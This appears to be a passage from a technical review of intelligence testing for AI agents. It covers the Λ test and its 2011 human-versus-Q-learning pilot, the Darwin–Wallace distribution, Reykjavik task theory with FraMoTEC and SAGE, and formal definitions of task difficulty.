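Because of this symmetry, a random agent's expected reward is zero, much as it is with Legg and Veness's sign bit. Every possible run has an equally likely counterpart in which Good and Evil have swapped places, so the agent's gains in one cancel its losses in the other.

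The master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) proves that the agent also can't get stuck in permanent reward or punishment. Good and Evil leave nothing in a cell while the agent is in it, so an agent that stands still soon gets zero at every step. It can always walk instead to a cell that Good or Evil has visited, and it will find a reward or a penalty there or on the way.

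With some programs, the starting positions would still determine how well the agent could do. Suppose the cells form a ring, and Good and Evil both step right when the agent shares a cell with either of them and left otherwise. From some starting positions, the agent can catch Evil but never Good. In Λ, Good and Evil therefore swap after random intervals.

### The 2011 pilot

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested a simplified version of Λ. Good and Evil repeated a fixed sequence of moves, whose average length equalled the number of cells. Rewards lasted for only one step, so the agent had to land on the same cell as Good to gain anything. The test was not adaptive. Everyone got seven environments, one of each size from 3 to 9 cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps, and each extra cell added 10, for a total of 350 steps.

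The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. They saw the cells as coloured squares and the agents as abstract symbols, because a skull for Evil would have revealed its role. An upward arrow in a green circle marked a positive reward. They were told to collect as many positive rewards as they could, and that speed didn't matter.

Their opponent was Q-learning, which Legg and Veness had also tested. It keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, as an estimate of the reward that will follow. After every step, it corrects the number it has just used:

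$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The agent was in situation s, took action a, received reward r and ended up in situation s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. In the pilot, a situation was a list of which cells held Good, Evil and the agent. Q-learning did exactly the same exercises as the people, but the two were never in an environment together.

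| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of complexity with reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |
| Sizes at which that correlation was significant | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Q-learning scored slightly higher than people, but the difference was not statistically significant (F(1,19) = 0.461, P = 0.506). If the two were equally good on average, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. The number of cells had no significant effect either (F(6,114) = 0.401, P = 0.877), and neither did relatively better at particular sizes.

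Both people and Q-learning earned less in more complex environments. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. Complexity accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's rewards, compared with 20% for Q-learning. Some of this difference is expected because the 20 people differed from one another, while Q-learning was the same algorithm every time.

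### Why didn't people do better?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They and others have suggested several explanations for the result.

The sample was small, so a larger study might have found a slight human advantage on these exercises, but probably not a large one. The published F value implies a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. The participants were also academics, whom Insa Cabrera expected to do better than the general population.

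Q-learning benefited from tuning. The researchers tried 400 combinations of α and γ, each in 1,000 sessions on random environments, and chose α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35. They also rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 2 and started every value in the table at 2. With these settings, the value of an untried action rises to 2.035 if it earns the full reward and falls to 1.985 if it earns nothing. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest value will therefore repeat an action after one success and try another after one failure. If γ were above 0.5, the value of an action that earned nothing would also rise, and the algorithm would tend to repeat it. However, the tuning sessions lasted 10,000 steps, so the researchers did not optimize the settings for exercises of 20 to 80 steps.

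Tuning also doesn't explain why people scored so low. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, ran several programs for 10,000 steps in an environment with eight cells. A program that moved to Good's cell whenever Good was next to it, and otherwise moved at random while avoiding Evil, averaged close to 0.5. An "oracle" that could see Good's next move reached about 0.83, and Q-learning slowly climbed to about 0.625. The programs that followed Good knew from the start which agent it was, and the pilot used different environments. The scores therefore aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a person who understood the game could have scored well above 0.237.

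In a questionnaire that Insa Cabrera reports, most participants said they had worked out how the exercises operated only about halfway through the test. Until then, they had mostly moved at random. By then, the sequences were getting longer, and participants found them hard to memorize. Some also said that the colours of the cells had distracted them. Q-learning did not have this problem because its input listed only the three positions. The underlying task was the same for both, but people first had to find out which parts of the display mattered.

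People could also carry over only their knowledge of how the game worked, because each exercise had a new layout and a new sequence. This took away one of their main advantages over Q-learning, which cannot transfer what it learns in one layout to another. Giving both more steps would not obviously have helped people relative to Q-learning, since Q-learning also improves with long practice.

The simplified environments also suited Q-learning because nine cells allow only 648 arrangements of Good, Evil and the agent, few enough to store in a table. Nothing in the environments reacted to the agent, and there was no noise. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say they kept the environments simple partly so that they could formally derive each environment's complexity.

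In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the environment distribution best explained the result. They argued that a universal distribution gives most of the weight to very simple patterns and almost none to environments with rich interaction. The test had looked neutral, with its abstract graph and the symmetry of Good and Evil, yet it failed to separate two very different systems. A distribution that favours no particular agent can still contain hardly any tasks in which one agent's strengths make a difference.

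The pilot can't confirm this explanation because its generator could not produce a reactive agent. Even a distribution that strongly favoured social environments would have made no difference unless the researchers had also widened the class. The result is evidence against this small part of Λ with these weights, but it provides little evidence about the universal distribution over the whole class.

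Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, still listed several possible explanations and concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". This conclusion assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. That is a reasonable check, like confirming that a new thermometer reads higher in boiling water than in ice. But if researchers keep changing a test until people outscore the algorithm, they will end up with a test of human strengths, which a universal test was supposed to avoid.

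### Adding other agents to the test

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted distributions that gave more weight to social skills, to environments that react, and to knowledge that builds up over time. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) proposed one in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence evolved among other intelligent beings, and cite research in which chimpanzees and children had similar skills with physical objects but children had better social skills. A randomly generated program will almost never contain another intelligent agent, so testing agents on such programs measures how well they would do in a world very unlike ours.

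Placing agents in the environment by hand doesn't solve the problem if they too come from a universal distribution. The probability of an environment μ with m agents in it is then

$$p(\mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) = 2^{-K(\mu)} \times 2^{-K(\pi_1)} \times \dots \times 2^{-K(\pi_m)}$$

If a capable agent needs a program of 1,000 bits, adding three of them multiplies the probability by 2^(−3,000).

The "Darwin–Wallace distribution", named after the two discoverers of natural selection, makes capable agents more common by removing weak ones. After each step, every agent faces a probability of dying that depends on R, its average reward so far:

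$$d = \delta\,\frac{1 - R}{2} + \varepsilon$$

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the best possible average has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with the worst has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. Occasionally, a new environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay, so agents that can cope with only one environment tend to die out. The agents that remain after i steps define the distribution of degree i. At higher degrees, a tested agent is more likely to meet others that can predict its behaviour and compete or cooperate with it.

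No one can compute this distribution exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest approximating it with tests. An evaluator puts a group of untested agents into shared environments, keeps most of the high scorers, and puts them in the next test. The agents' level can keep rising past that of humans, which couldn't happen if the evaluator only copied the environments people live in.

The proposal leaves many choices open, including the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rate and the reference machines. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, some universal machine could produce roughly the same distribution directly. The Darwin–Wallace distribution is therefore another way of choosing the weights, though one with a reason behind it. Another drawback is that an agent's score depends on which agents came before it, so two evaluators who started with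 different groups could end up with different tests.

An early experiment in Insa Cabrera's thesis put Q-learning in the same environments as the random agent, the follower and the oracle, without making them share rewards. Q-learning did worse than it had alone, while the follower and the oracle were unaffected. The extra agents multiplied the number of situations in Q-learning's table, though they did not make Good any harder to catch. Adding agents can therefore lower an algorithm's score without testing any social skill. The experiment did not include people, so it can't show whether people would score differently from Q-learning in social environments.

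The researchers later named the pilot's test, with its same seven environments, Λone. They said new prototypes were under development to address limitations such as its fixed level of complexity and unreactive agents. To find out which limitation mattered, they would have to change one at a time. In the pilot, the number of cells, the number of steps and the average sequence length all rose together, while participants were still learning how the game worked. The flat scores across sizes could mean that size made no difference, or that extra time and growing experience made up for harder environments.

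## How can tasks be described so that each feature can be changed separately?

To change one feature at a time, which the 2011 pilot did not do, an evaluator needs a description of the task-environment that specifies each feature separately. BF programs are poorly suited to this because no single character sets how far the agent can see or how late its actions take effect, and changing one character can alter everything the program does.

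A group at Reykjavik University has developed task descriptions that are easier to adjust. Its first tool, Merlin (2014), generated Markov decision problems, which are tasks where the result of an action depends only on the current state and the action. According to Belenchia's master's thesis, *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, an evaluator could set Merlin's states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards independently, and could choose how far two goals in the same problem helped or hindered each other. The group soon decided that Merlin fell well short of what a test of general systems needs, and wrote down what was missing.

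### What a framework has to allow

In 2015, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, set out three requirements:

- An evaluator should be able to build task-environments easily, combine them, take them apart, and scale or tune them with predictable effects.
- The framework should generate tasks automatically from a description as loose or as detailed as the evaluator likes, and make them grow as the tested system improves.
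- It should support analysis, so that the evaluator can work out how complex a task is, how similar it is to another, and how much of it the agent can see and control.

Predictability is the hard part, because an evaluator usually has to run some systems to find out what a parameter does.

Thórisson and colleagues also list eleven properties that the framework should support and, where possible, let the evaluator adjust. The table groups them and shows what each might mean in the key-and-door class.

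| | Property | Example with keys and doors |
|---|---|---|
| How the environment behaves | Determinism | A key works only nine times out of ten |
| | Dynamism | Doors close by themselves after a while |
| | Periodicity | One door opens every tenth step |
| | Ergodicity (whether the agent can undo mistakes) | A key breaks in the wrong lock |
| Space and time | Continuity | The agent can stand anywhere, not only in a cell |
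| | Asynchronicity | The doors don't wait while the agent thinks |
| What the agent can do | Observability | The agent sees only the room it is in |
| | Controllability | Moves take effect one step late |
| How much happens at once | Parallel causal chains | The agent needs a key and also a lamp whose battery is running down |
| | Number of agents | Another agent wants the same keys |
| The experiment | Repeatability | The same seed produces the same accidents |

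Delay has no row of its own because it can affect either what the agent sees or what it controls.

Even when each property has its own setting, the effects of the properties can depend on each other. For example, asynchronicity makes no difference in a grid where nothing moves by itself and there is no deadline, because the agent loses nothing by thinking for longer. It matters if the grid has doors that close on their own.

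### Changing one task line by line

Thórisson and colleagues propose a description language built from a few small operations, such as arithmetic, comparisons and random numbers. With small parts, people can inspect a large task, and an evaluator can change it in small steps. Their example is a task in which an agent has to reach a goal on a plane. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
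START      gx = 3, gy = 3      (goal)
           ax = 4, ay = 10     (agent)
DYNAMICS   ax(t) = ax(t-dt) + dx(t)
           ay(t) = ay(t-dt) + dy(t)
REWARD     10 if the agent is on the goal, otherwise -1
END        when the reward is positive
SEES       ax, ay, gx, gy
CONTROLS   dx and dy, each of them -1, 0 or 1
```

Here t is the current time and dt is the length of one time step. The starting values and dynamics mostly describe the environment, while the reward and the ending describe the task. The last two lines connect the agent to both. The agent can move diagonally, so the fastest route takes seven moves. The agent receives six penalties of −1 and one reward of 10, for a total of 4.

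To make the space continuous, Thórisson and colleagues replace the two controls with an angle. The steps become dx(t) = dt · cos(angle) and dy(t) = dt · sin(angle), and the agent earns the reward when it is less than 1 unit from the goal. This tests whether a learner can handle infinitely many positions and directions, which a table like Q-learning's can't store.

However, the edit also changes several other things. The agent can no longer stand still, a diagonal move no longer covers more distance than a straight one, and the goal is now a disc instead of a point. The score also now depends on dt. With dt = 1, an agent that walks straight to the goal arrives in seven steps and still scores 4. With dt = 0.1, the same walk at the same speed takes 61 steps and scores −50, because the penalty applies at every step. An evaluator would have to multiply the penalty by dt to keep the scores comparable.

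Thórisson and colleagues say that it is much easier to make a continuous task look discrete to the agent than to make a discrete task continuous. The evaluator rounds what the agent sees and does to whole numbers, which changes only the resolution and leaves the underlying physics the same.

Their next edit makes the goal move. They delete the fixed value of gx and add gx(t) = 4 + 3 · sin(t) to the dynamics, so the goal swings between x = 1 and x = 7 about once every 6.3 units of time. At its fastest, it moves three times as fast as the agent. This is meant to make the task more dynamic and periodic. An agent that learns the rhythm can go to where the goal will be instead of chasing it.

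With the original starting positions, though, an agent can succeed without learning the rhythm. If it ignores the goal and walks straight down from (4, 10), the goal moves into its path after about 6.1 units of time. The evaluator would need to vary the starting positions to distinguish agents that predict the movement from agents that get lucky.

The moving goal also works only in the continuous version. On the original grid with dt = 1, the agent's position is always a whole number, but 4 + 3 · sin(t) is never a whole number after the start. The agent could therefore never reach the goal exactly, so changing one line would have made the task impossible.

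The last edit limits what the agent sees, so that it learns its own position one time step late and sees the goal only at every other step. The delay tests whether the agent can work out its current position from its earlier position and what it has done since. The gaps test whether it can remember the goal's position, or predict its movement, while the goal is out of sight. Both tests are easy if nothing else has changed, because moves always succeed and the goal never moves. The agent can then add its last move to its last known position and remember where it last saw the goal. Random slips would make the delay harder to handle, and a moving goal would make the gaps harder.

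To find out how limited sight affects an agent's performance, an evaluator should therefore run four versions of the task, using a still goal and a moving goal, each with and without the gaps. If an agent fails only when the goal both moves and disappears, it probably can't predict the movement. If it also fails when a still goal disappears, poor memory is more likely the cause.

The language also lets evaluators draw a task as a graph, with arrows showing which values affect which others. Thórisson and colleagues suggest that a task may be easier when the controls, observations and rewards are close together in the graph, and that observations away from the path to a reward may act as distractors. They warn of a "butterfly effect", in which a small change in the code has a large effect on the task. For example, the graph of the task with the moving goal looks almost the same whether or not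 the agent can reach the goal. They suggest building each task by making known changes to a small, well-understood one, so that the evaluator can trace the effect of each change.

By 2015, researchers had used this approach to create mazes and games with logic about as complex as that of Pac-Man and Pong, but the language itself was still a proposal.

### Measuring tasks by time and energy

A language for writing tasks doesn't by itself provide a scale for comparing them. In their 2016 paper on task theory, Thórisson and colleagues looked for one in physics. They describe a world as

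$$W = \langle V, F, S_0, D, R \rangle$$

V is the set of variables, such as a car's position and speed. F is the set of rules that turn the world's current state into the next one, and S₀ is the starting state. D gives the values that each variable can take, and R lists relations that always hold between variables. An environment is the part of a world that matters for a particular task or agent.

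The task description represents the agent's body as two lists of variables, those the agent can read and those it can set. It does not include the AI system that controls the body, so giving a robot a better camera changes the task, but giving it a better learning algorithm does not.

Every realistic task in this theory has a deadline and an energy budget. In the paper's example, a car with a mass of 2 starts at rest at position 2 and has to pass position 10 on a frictionless surface. The car has 10 joules of energy, and the agent can see its position and set its power to anything from 0 to 10 joules per second. At full power, the energy runs out after one second, and the car coasts past the target at 2.863 seconds. At a steady 0.15 joules per second, the car passes the target at 9.865 seconds with 8.52 joules left.

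Steady low power is not the cheapest way to arrive at that time. A short burst at full power followed by coasting takes the same 9.865 seconds but uses about 0.66 joules instead of 1.48, because the car picks up speed sooner. The same physics gives the least energy for any deadline:

| Deadline | Least energy needed |
|---|---|
| 2.863 seconds | 10 joules |
| 5 seconds | 2.65 joules |
| 9.865 seconds | 0.66 joules |

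An evaluator can compare any agent with these figures. An agent that takes 5 seconds and uses 5.3 joules has used twice the energy it needed, regardless of how other agents scored. The task needs a deadline because, without friction, the minimum energy approaches zero as the allowed time increases.

This scale works well for driving but is much less informative for tasks in which the agent mostly has to work something out. Pushing a box and finding the right button among a thousand could take the same time and energy but be hard for completely different reasons. Thórisson and colleagues also acknowledge that V and F would be very large even for washing the dishes or buying bread.

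They also propose measuring the ratio of solutions to possible action sequences, which captures some of what time and energy miss. This ratio is the probability that an agent acting at random will succeed. In the original version of the goal task, the agent has nine possible moves at each step, so there are 9⁷ = 4,782,969 sequences of seven moves. To reach the goal, it has to move down every time, and its sideways moves have to add up to −1. Only 357 sequences do this, or about 1 in 13,400.

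An evaluator could calculate this ratio under different limits on time, energy and other resources to give each task a position in a multidimensional space. The distance between two tasks would then measure how much they differ. But counting every sequence is feasible only for very small tasks, so the plan depends on being able to calculate the ratio for a large task from its parts.

### Experiments with FraMoTEC

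Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, in *FraMoTEC*, turned some of these ideas into a Python program in 2016 and published the code. An evaluator builds a task from six kinds of parts:

- Objects hold a value, such as a car's position, along with physical properties such as mass, speed and friction.
- Motors turn energy into force on an object.
- Sensors report an object's value, with noise or rounding if the evaluator wants it.
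- Transitions add rules, such as making a car lighter as it burns fuel.
- Goals give a target value, a tolerance and time limits, and can require other goals to come first.
- Systems group other parts together, so that the evaluator can replace one kind of car with another and leave everything else alone.

The simplest task is a one-dimensional car race with one object, one motor, one sensor and one goal. Adding a second goal, that the car's speed must be zero, turns the race into a parking task. The evaluator can also give ranges instead of fixed starting values, and the program then draws values from them to create different instances of the task.

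Thorarensen and colleagues tested SARSA, a learning algorithm similar to Q-learning except that it updates its estimates using the action it takes next instead of the best one available. At each decision, it could choose full power forwards, full power backwards or no power. They had also tried half power in each direction but removed it because it made the learner perform worse.

In the race, the agent had 60 seconds and 5,000 joules to get within 5 units of the target with a 200-watt motor. At full power, the energy would last 25 seconds. The other task added a "plotter" that the agent had to switch on after reaching the target. The plotter locked the agent's position while it was on, so switching it on too early left the agent stuck in the wrong place.

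The learner first practised on easier versions of each task that started closer to the target. It then had 200 attempts at the real task, learning throughout. The program plotted the time and energy of each attempt alongside a curve of the least energy needed for each finishing time. Such a plot shows whether a learner is getting faster, using less energy or both, which a success rate would not show.

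Thorarensen and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations of the software, and they would make a poor controlled comparison. The plotter task adds an object, a motor, a sensor, a rule and a goal, and raises the energy budget from 5,000 to 10,000 joules. If a learner did worse on it, the evaluator could not tell which change was responsible. It would be more informative to add the plotter first and then the lock, keeping the energy budget the same.

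Thorarensen and colleagues also wrote a controller by hand for the plotter task. It drives at full power towards the target, and when it is close enough, it turns off the motor and switches on the plotter. It did much better than SARSA and was more consistent, but it did not improve over the 200 attempts. They say this was to be expected, because they had given it knowledge that SARSA had to discover. An evaluator should therefore look at change over time as well as the final score, because a program that already contains the solution can greatly outperform a learner that is still finding it, without being the better learner.

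In the last experiment, a generator produced tasks with N objects, each of which had to move from around 3 to around 10. The agent had one power source, which it could direct to only one object at a time. A simple hand-written controller always pushed the object furthest from its goal. It made 100 attempts with 10 objects and 100 with 20. The 20-object task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much, and Thorarensen and colleagues concluded that the controller seemed to scale well.

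But physics alone could explain that result. Suppose there is no friction and the controller divides its power evenly. Each object keeps moving while the controller pushes the others, so the time needed grows with the cube root of the number of objects. Doubling the number of objects would then add only about 26% to the time and energy. If a controller needed 80% more, for example, that would be less than double but still much more than necessary. To judge the controller, an evaluator would need to know the minimum time and energy for both numbers of objects. Thorarensen and colleagues leave for future work the question of how an extra dimension or goal changes these minimums.

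They also checked FraMoTEC against the eleven properties from 2015. The program handled continuous values, noise, and limits on sensors and motors well. Evaluators had to write their own code for periodic events, asynchronous actions, and most interactions between agents. Automatic generation was at an early stage. Repeatability required agents and sensors to have their own random number generators, so that their draws did not affect the environment's.

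### Swapping left and right

According to Belenchia, the group's next program, SAGE (2020), evolved from FraMoTEC and was designed to test both specialised and general systems. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues used SAGE to change a single feature of a well-known task and see how five learners reacted.

In the cart-pole task, a pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep the pole upright. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. An agent succeeded once its attempts lasted an average of 195 time steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 attempts in a row.

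The experiment had three phases. In phase A1, the agents learned the task with normal controls. In phase B, the controls were reversed, so "left" pushed the cart right. In phase A2, the controls returned to normal.

Reversing the controls does not change how hard the task is for a beginner. Any sequence of actions that balances the pole in phase A1 also works in phase B if the agent swaps left and right. The minimum energy needed to solve the task and the proportion of action sequences that solve it stay the same. If an agent does worse in phase B, its earlier learning must be the reason.

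All five learners did much worse as soon as the controls changed, and most needed a long time to recover. Two of them, Q-learning and a version of it that uses neural networks, reached the success criterion faster after each change than in the phase before. Eberding and colleagues attribute this to their continued exploration, meaning their use of random actions. But both began phase A1 by acting entirely at random and explored less as they went on, and the researchers did not reset the exploration rate when the controls changed. A simpler explanation may therefore be that some of the extra time in phase A1 came from random moves that the learners no longer made later.

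Two other learners, policy gradient and actor-critic, took longer to retrain than to learn the task at first. Eberding and colleagues suggest that these methods must unlearn their old behaviour before learning the new one. They tested this on the actor-critic by making phase B last 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 attempts while keeping the other phases at 250. The longer phase B lasted, the worse the learner did in phase A2. This is good evidence for their explanation because only that one parameter changed.

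The fifth learner, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), is a reasoning system designed for general intelligence. It was the only learner that did about as well in phase A2 as in phase A1, which suggests that it had kept what it learned at the start.

The comparison between ONA and the other learners is less controlled than the comparison between phases. Q-learning and ONA can't handle continuous values, so the researchers divided the observations into ranges for them. This gave Q-learning 2,592 possible situations and ONA only 256, while the other three learners received the exact values. ONA's ranges also had boundaries at the vertical and about one degree to either side, where small differences matter for balancing. ONA also had a third action, which was not to push. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the observations gives a learner some of the designer's knowledge.

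Under the group's own theory, the agent's body is part of the task, so ONA and the other learners were not doing the same task. The experiment supports claims about how each learner reacted to the change, but it can't show how much of ONA's advantage came from how it learns. To find out, an evaluator could give all five learners ONA's 256 situations and three actions.

In a further test, some of the agents received a signal showing whether the controls were reversed. The signal helped ONA, the actor-critic and the neural version of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning and the policy gradient learner never reached the success criterion with it, possibly because the researchers had not adjusted these two learners' settings for it. The signal also doubles the number of situations in Q-learning's table, so useful information can make a task harder for a learner that cannot generalise from one situation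 to another.

### Predicting what happens when tasks are combined

The most ambitious aim of task theory is to let evaluators predict the properties of a large task from its parts. Thórisson and colleagues give one rule for doing this. When an agent does one task after another, the tasks' ratios of solutions to action sequences multiply. If the agent in the goal task has to reach the goal in seven moves and then return to its starting point in another seven, its chance of succeeding at random is 1/13,400 times 1/13,400, or about 1 in 180 million.

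The rule holds only if each task has its own budget. Suppose an agent has to find the correct button in one pair and then in another. If it gets two tries at the first pair and one at the second, the ratios are 3/4 and 1/2, which multiply to 3/8. If it can divide the three tries as it likes, the combined ratio is 1/2, because a quick success on the first pair leaves more tries for the second. Real tasks usually share time and energy in this way. The agent's actions in the first task can also change where it starts the second, as when a car arrives too fast to make the next turn.

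Belenchia offers more detailed rules, based on diagrams in which arrows show what causes what. Each diagram marks the variables that the agent can set, those it can observe and those that make up the goal. To combine two tasks, the evaluator merges the variables they share and adds an arrow wherever a variable in one task affects a variable in the other. To divide a task, the evaluator looks for mechanisms that the agent can change independently. For example, opening a bicycle lock with three separate wheels has three subtasks, but only two if one wheel sets the first two digits together.

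How a lock's combinations are divided among its wheels can affect how many tries an agent needs, even when the number of combinations stays the same. A lock with three wheels of 10 positions each has 1,000 combinations, as does a lock with one wheel of 10 positions and one of 100. If the agent can feel when a wheel is in the right place, it needs at most 30 tries for the first lock and 110 for the second. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, the agent may need 1,000 tries for either. A diagram that includes what the agent can feel would show this difference.

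Belenchia also discusses ways to measure a task's "intricacy", which is supposed to depend only on the task, unlike difficulty, which also depends on the agent. One candidate is the ratio of solutions to action sequences. Belenchia argues that irrelevant variables do not change the task, for example when a room has three switches that control a light and 997 that do nothing.

The ratio doesn't always satisfy this principle. If the agent sets all the switches at once, one combination in eight works, however many useless switches there are. But if it flips one switch at a time and has to flip all three working switches in three moves, 6 of the 27 possible sequences succeed without the useless switches, compared with 6 in a billion when they are included. The result depends on how the evaluator describes the agent's actions, so two evaluators would have to agree on that description before comparing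 their ratios. Belenchia prefers to measure the smallest number of cause-and-effect models an agent needs for the task, which the useless switches wouldn't change in either case.

These rules show how the parts of a combined task affect each other, but they don't give the minimum time and energy the task needs or predict how well a particular agent will do. Belenchia proposed several experiments to test the theory, such as making a task steadily more intricate to see where different learners fail, but left them for later. Belenchia also says that the work may not meet all the requirements set in 2016. Task theory and intricacy were still part of the group's work in a thesis by Talevi (2023).

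The programme has produced a usable way of describing tasks, two working simulators and at least one experiment in which changing a single feature gave a clear result. The experiments use only small physical tasks with at most a few dozen variables. None of them compares two systems that were given different tasks, although enabling such comparisons was the group's main argument for developing a task theory.

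Other researchers have built tools with similar aims without a general theory. In *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*, Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues present a simulator that lets researchers specify the distributions of training and test tasks. They built it partly because existing benchmarks gave researchers too little control over the factors behind each task.

*EnvOS* (2026) uses controlled changes to test agents that operate computers. An evaluator starts with a general kind of change that could happen in many applications and turns it into a specific event in one task. The event's description specifies what changes, what triggers the change, how the agent can find out about it, and that it happens only once. People still write the tasks' objectives.

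*EnvOS* requires checks on a changed task before it is used, to confirm that the agent can still complete it, that the agent receives the intended observations, and that the scoring program still judges the result correctly. These checks address the "butterfly effect" more directly than a graph of the task does. The completion check would have caught the moving goal that an agent on a grid can never reach, and the scoring check could have caught the penalty that grows when the time step gets shorter.

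## How is difficulty defined, set and checked?

When an evaluator makes a task harder, for example by adding two false keys to a grid, "harder" can mean that the task takes longer to describe, that a solution takes more effort to find, or that more systems fail. These often do not increase together, and when a test has an "easy" and a "hard" setting, it is not always clear which of them the setting controls.

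### Long descriptions and long solutions

In the key-and-door class, a task can have a very long description and an easy solution. Suppose 1,000 false keys are scattered at random over a grid of 100 by 100 cells with one door. An exact description has to record where every false key is, which takes about 4,700 bits. But if the agent can see which key is real, it fetches that key, opens the door and walks to the goal, just as it would without the false keys.

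The gap between a short description and a long solution can be far larger than in the grid 1,000 cells wide. For example, a row of 20 levers, all down at the start, could replace the key. The agent can always flip lever 1. It can flip any other lever only when the lever just before it is up and all the levers before that one are down. The door opens when lever 20 is up and the rest are down. These rules fit in a few sentences, but the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 flips.

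To avoid both problems, an evaluator can measure difficulty by how often systems or people fail. This needs no theory of the task, but the result depends on who took the test. For example, long division is hard for most eight-year-olds but easy for a calculator.

Some designers set difficulty partly by judging what people would find hard. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), a language model has to work out a hidden mechanism by interacting with it. When the mechanism is an algorithm, bubble sort and the Fibonacci sequence count as easy, and heapsort and the sieve of Eratosthenes count as hard. This order may suit students better than language models, which have probably read about all four many times. The cipher labels have a firmer basis, because easy ciphers preserve the pattern of character frequencies and hard ones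 almost destroy it, which removes a clue that any solver could use.

### The effort of finding a solution

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, derives difficulty from a task's solutions instead of its description. A solution here is a policy for choosing the agent's actions. Each policy π has an expected score between 0 and 1 on the task μ. The evaluator sets a tolerance ε, and a policy is acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε. The difficulty is then

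$$\hbar(\mu) = \min_{\pi\ \text{acceptable}} \left\{ L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) \right\}$$

L is the length of the policy in bits, and S is the expected number of computing steps it takes per attempt. Like the Kt^max measure from the anytime test, the formula combines length with running time, but it applies to the program that solves the task, whereas Kt^max applied to the program that simulates the environment.

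The logarithm comes from imagining a search for the solution. There are about 2^L programs of length L, and trying each for S steps takes about 2^L × S steps. The logarithm of that product is L + log₂ S. A difficulty of 20 therefore means a search of roughly a million steps, and each extra point doubles that number.

Under this definition, the 1,000 false keys add no difficulty, because the same policy still works. The levers also have a short policy, which is to make whichever legal flip does not undo the previous one. The million flips add only about 20 to the difficulty, because only the logarithm of their number counts.

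The tolerance matters because a simple policy may be good enough. Researchers have tested whether dolphins, sea lions and many other animals can choose between two panels of dots, for example by rewarding them for picking the panel with fewer. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more dots. Hernández-Orallo tried a program that doesn't count the dots. It checks 100 random points on each panel and picks the panel where fewer of those points are black. It scored about 87%, compared with about 75% when it checked 10 points per panel and 57.5% when it checked one. Many studies treat 80% as success, so the 100-point version would pass without counting the dots. If the evaluator demands 95%, the simplest acceptable policy may have to count them.

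When a task involves chance, the search also has to run each policy several times to find out whether it is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo adds a third term for this, log₂ B, where B is the number of runs needed:

$$B = \frac{z^2 \times \text{variance of the score}}{(\text{margin above the threshold})^2}$$

The constant z depends on how confident the evaluator wants to be and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In one of his examples, a 10-bit policy takes 200 steps per run and has to average at least 0.5. If it always scores 1, four runs are enough to confirm that it meets the threshold, and the difficulty is 10 + log₂(200 × 4) = 19.6. If it always scores 0.51, confirming this takes 93 runs, and the difficulty is 24.2. The difficulty is higher because verifying the policy takes about 23 times as many steps, although its length and its steps per run are the same.

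Evaluators can rarely calculate this difficulty, because they would first have to find the simplest acceptable policy. The result also depends on the reference machine, as with any measure of program length. The formula assumes that solvers search from scratch, but people and language models already know a lot. A door that opens with a key and a gate that opens with an unmarked switch could have equally short solutions, but most solvers have only seen the first before.

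Hernández-Orallo also separates the difficulty of acquiring a policy from the difficulty of applying it. Learning to add from examples is a different problem from adding 234 and 998 when one already knows how to add.

### Why a single instance has no difficulty of its own

The definition does not work for a single instance. Grid A from the key-and-door class can be solved by a fixed list of 13 moves, which takes 26 bits at two bits per move, far fewer than any program that reads the grid and looks for a key would need. Similarly, "answer 2" solves both 6 ÷ 3 and 1252 ÷ 626, although the second division is harder for most people.

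Hernández-Orallo therefore defines an instance's difficulty relative to its whole class. The evaluator finds the simplest policy for the class at each tolerance level, from very lenient to very strict. The instance's difficulty is the effort of the simplest of these policies that succeeds on it. Listing 13 moves no longer helps, because that list fails on almost every other grid.

Suppose one of these policies carries the nearest key to the door, and a longer one first checks whether the key is real. In grids B and C, a false key is closer to the start than the real one, so the simpler policy fails. With another seed, both false keys could be in the room beyond the door. The simpler policy would then succeed, and the instance would be easier even though it also has d = 2.

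This definition makes unusual instances difficult. If an instance needs a trick that helps nowhere else, only a policy for a very strict tolerance will include that trick. Hernández-Orallo does not present the formula as final. It can leave some instances without a difficulty value, because no policy in the series succeeds on them.

### One setting that changes many features

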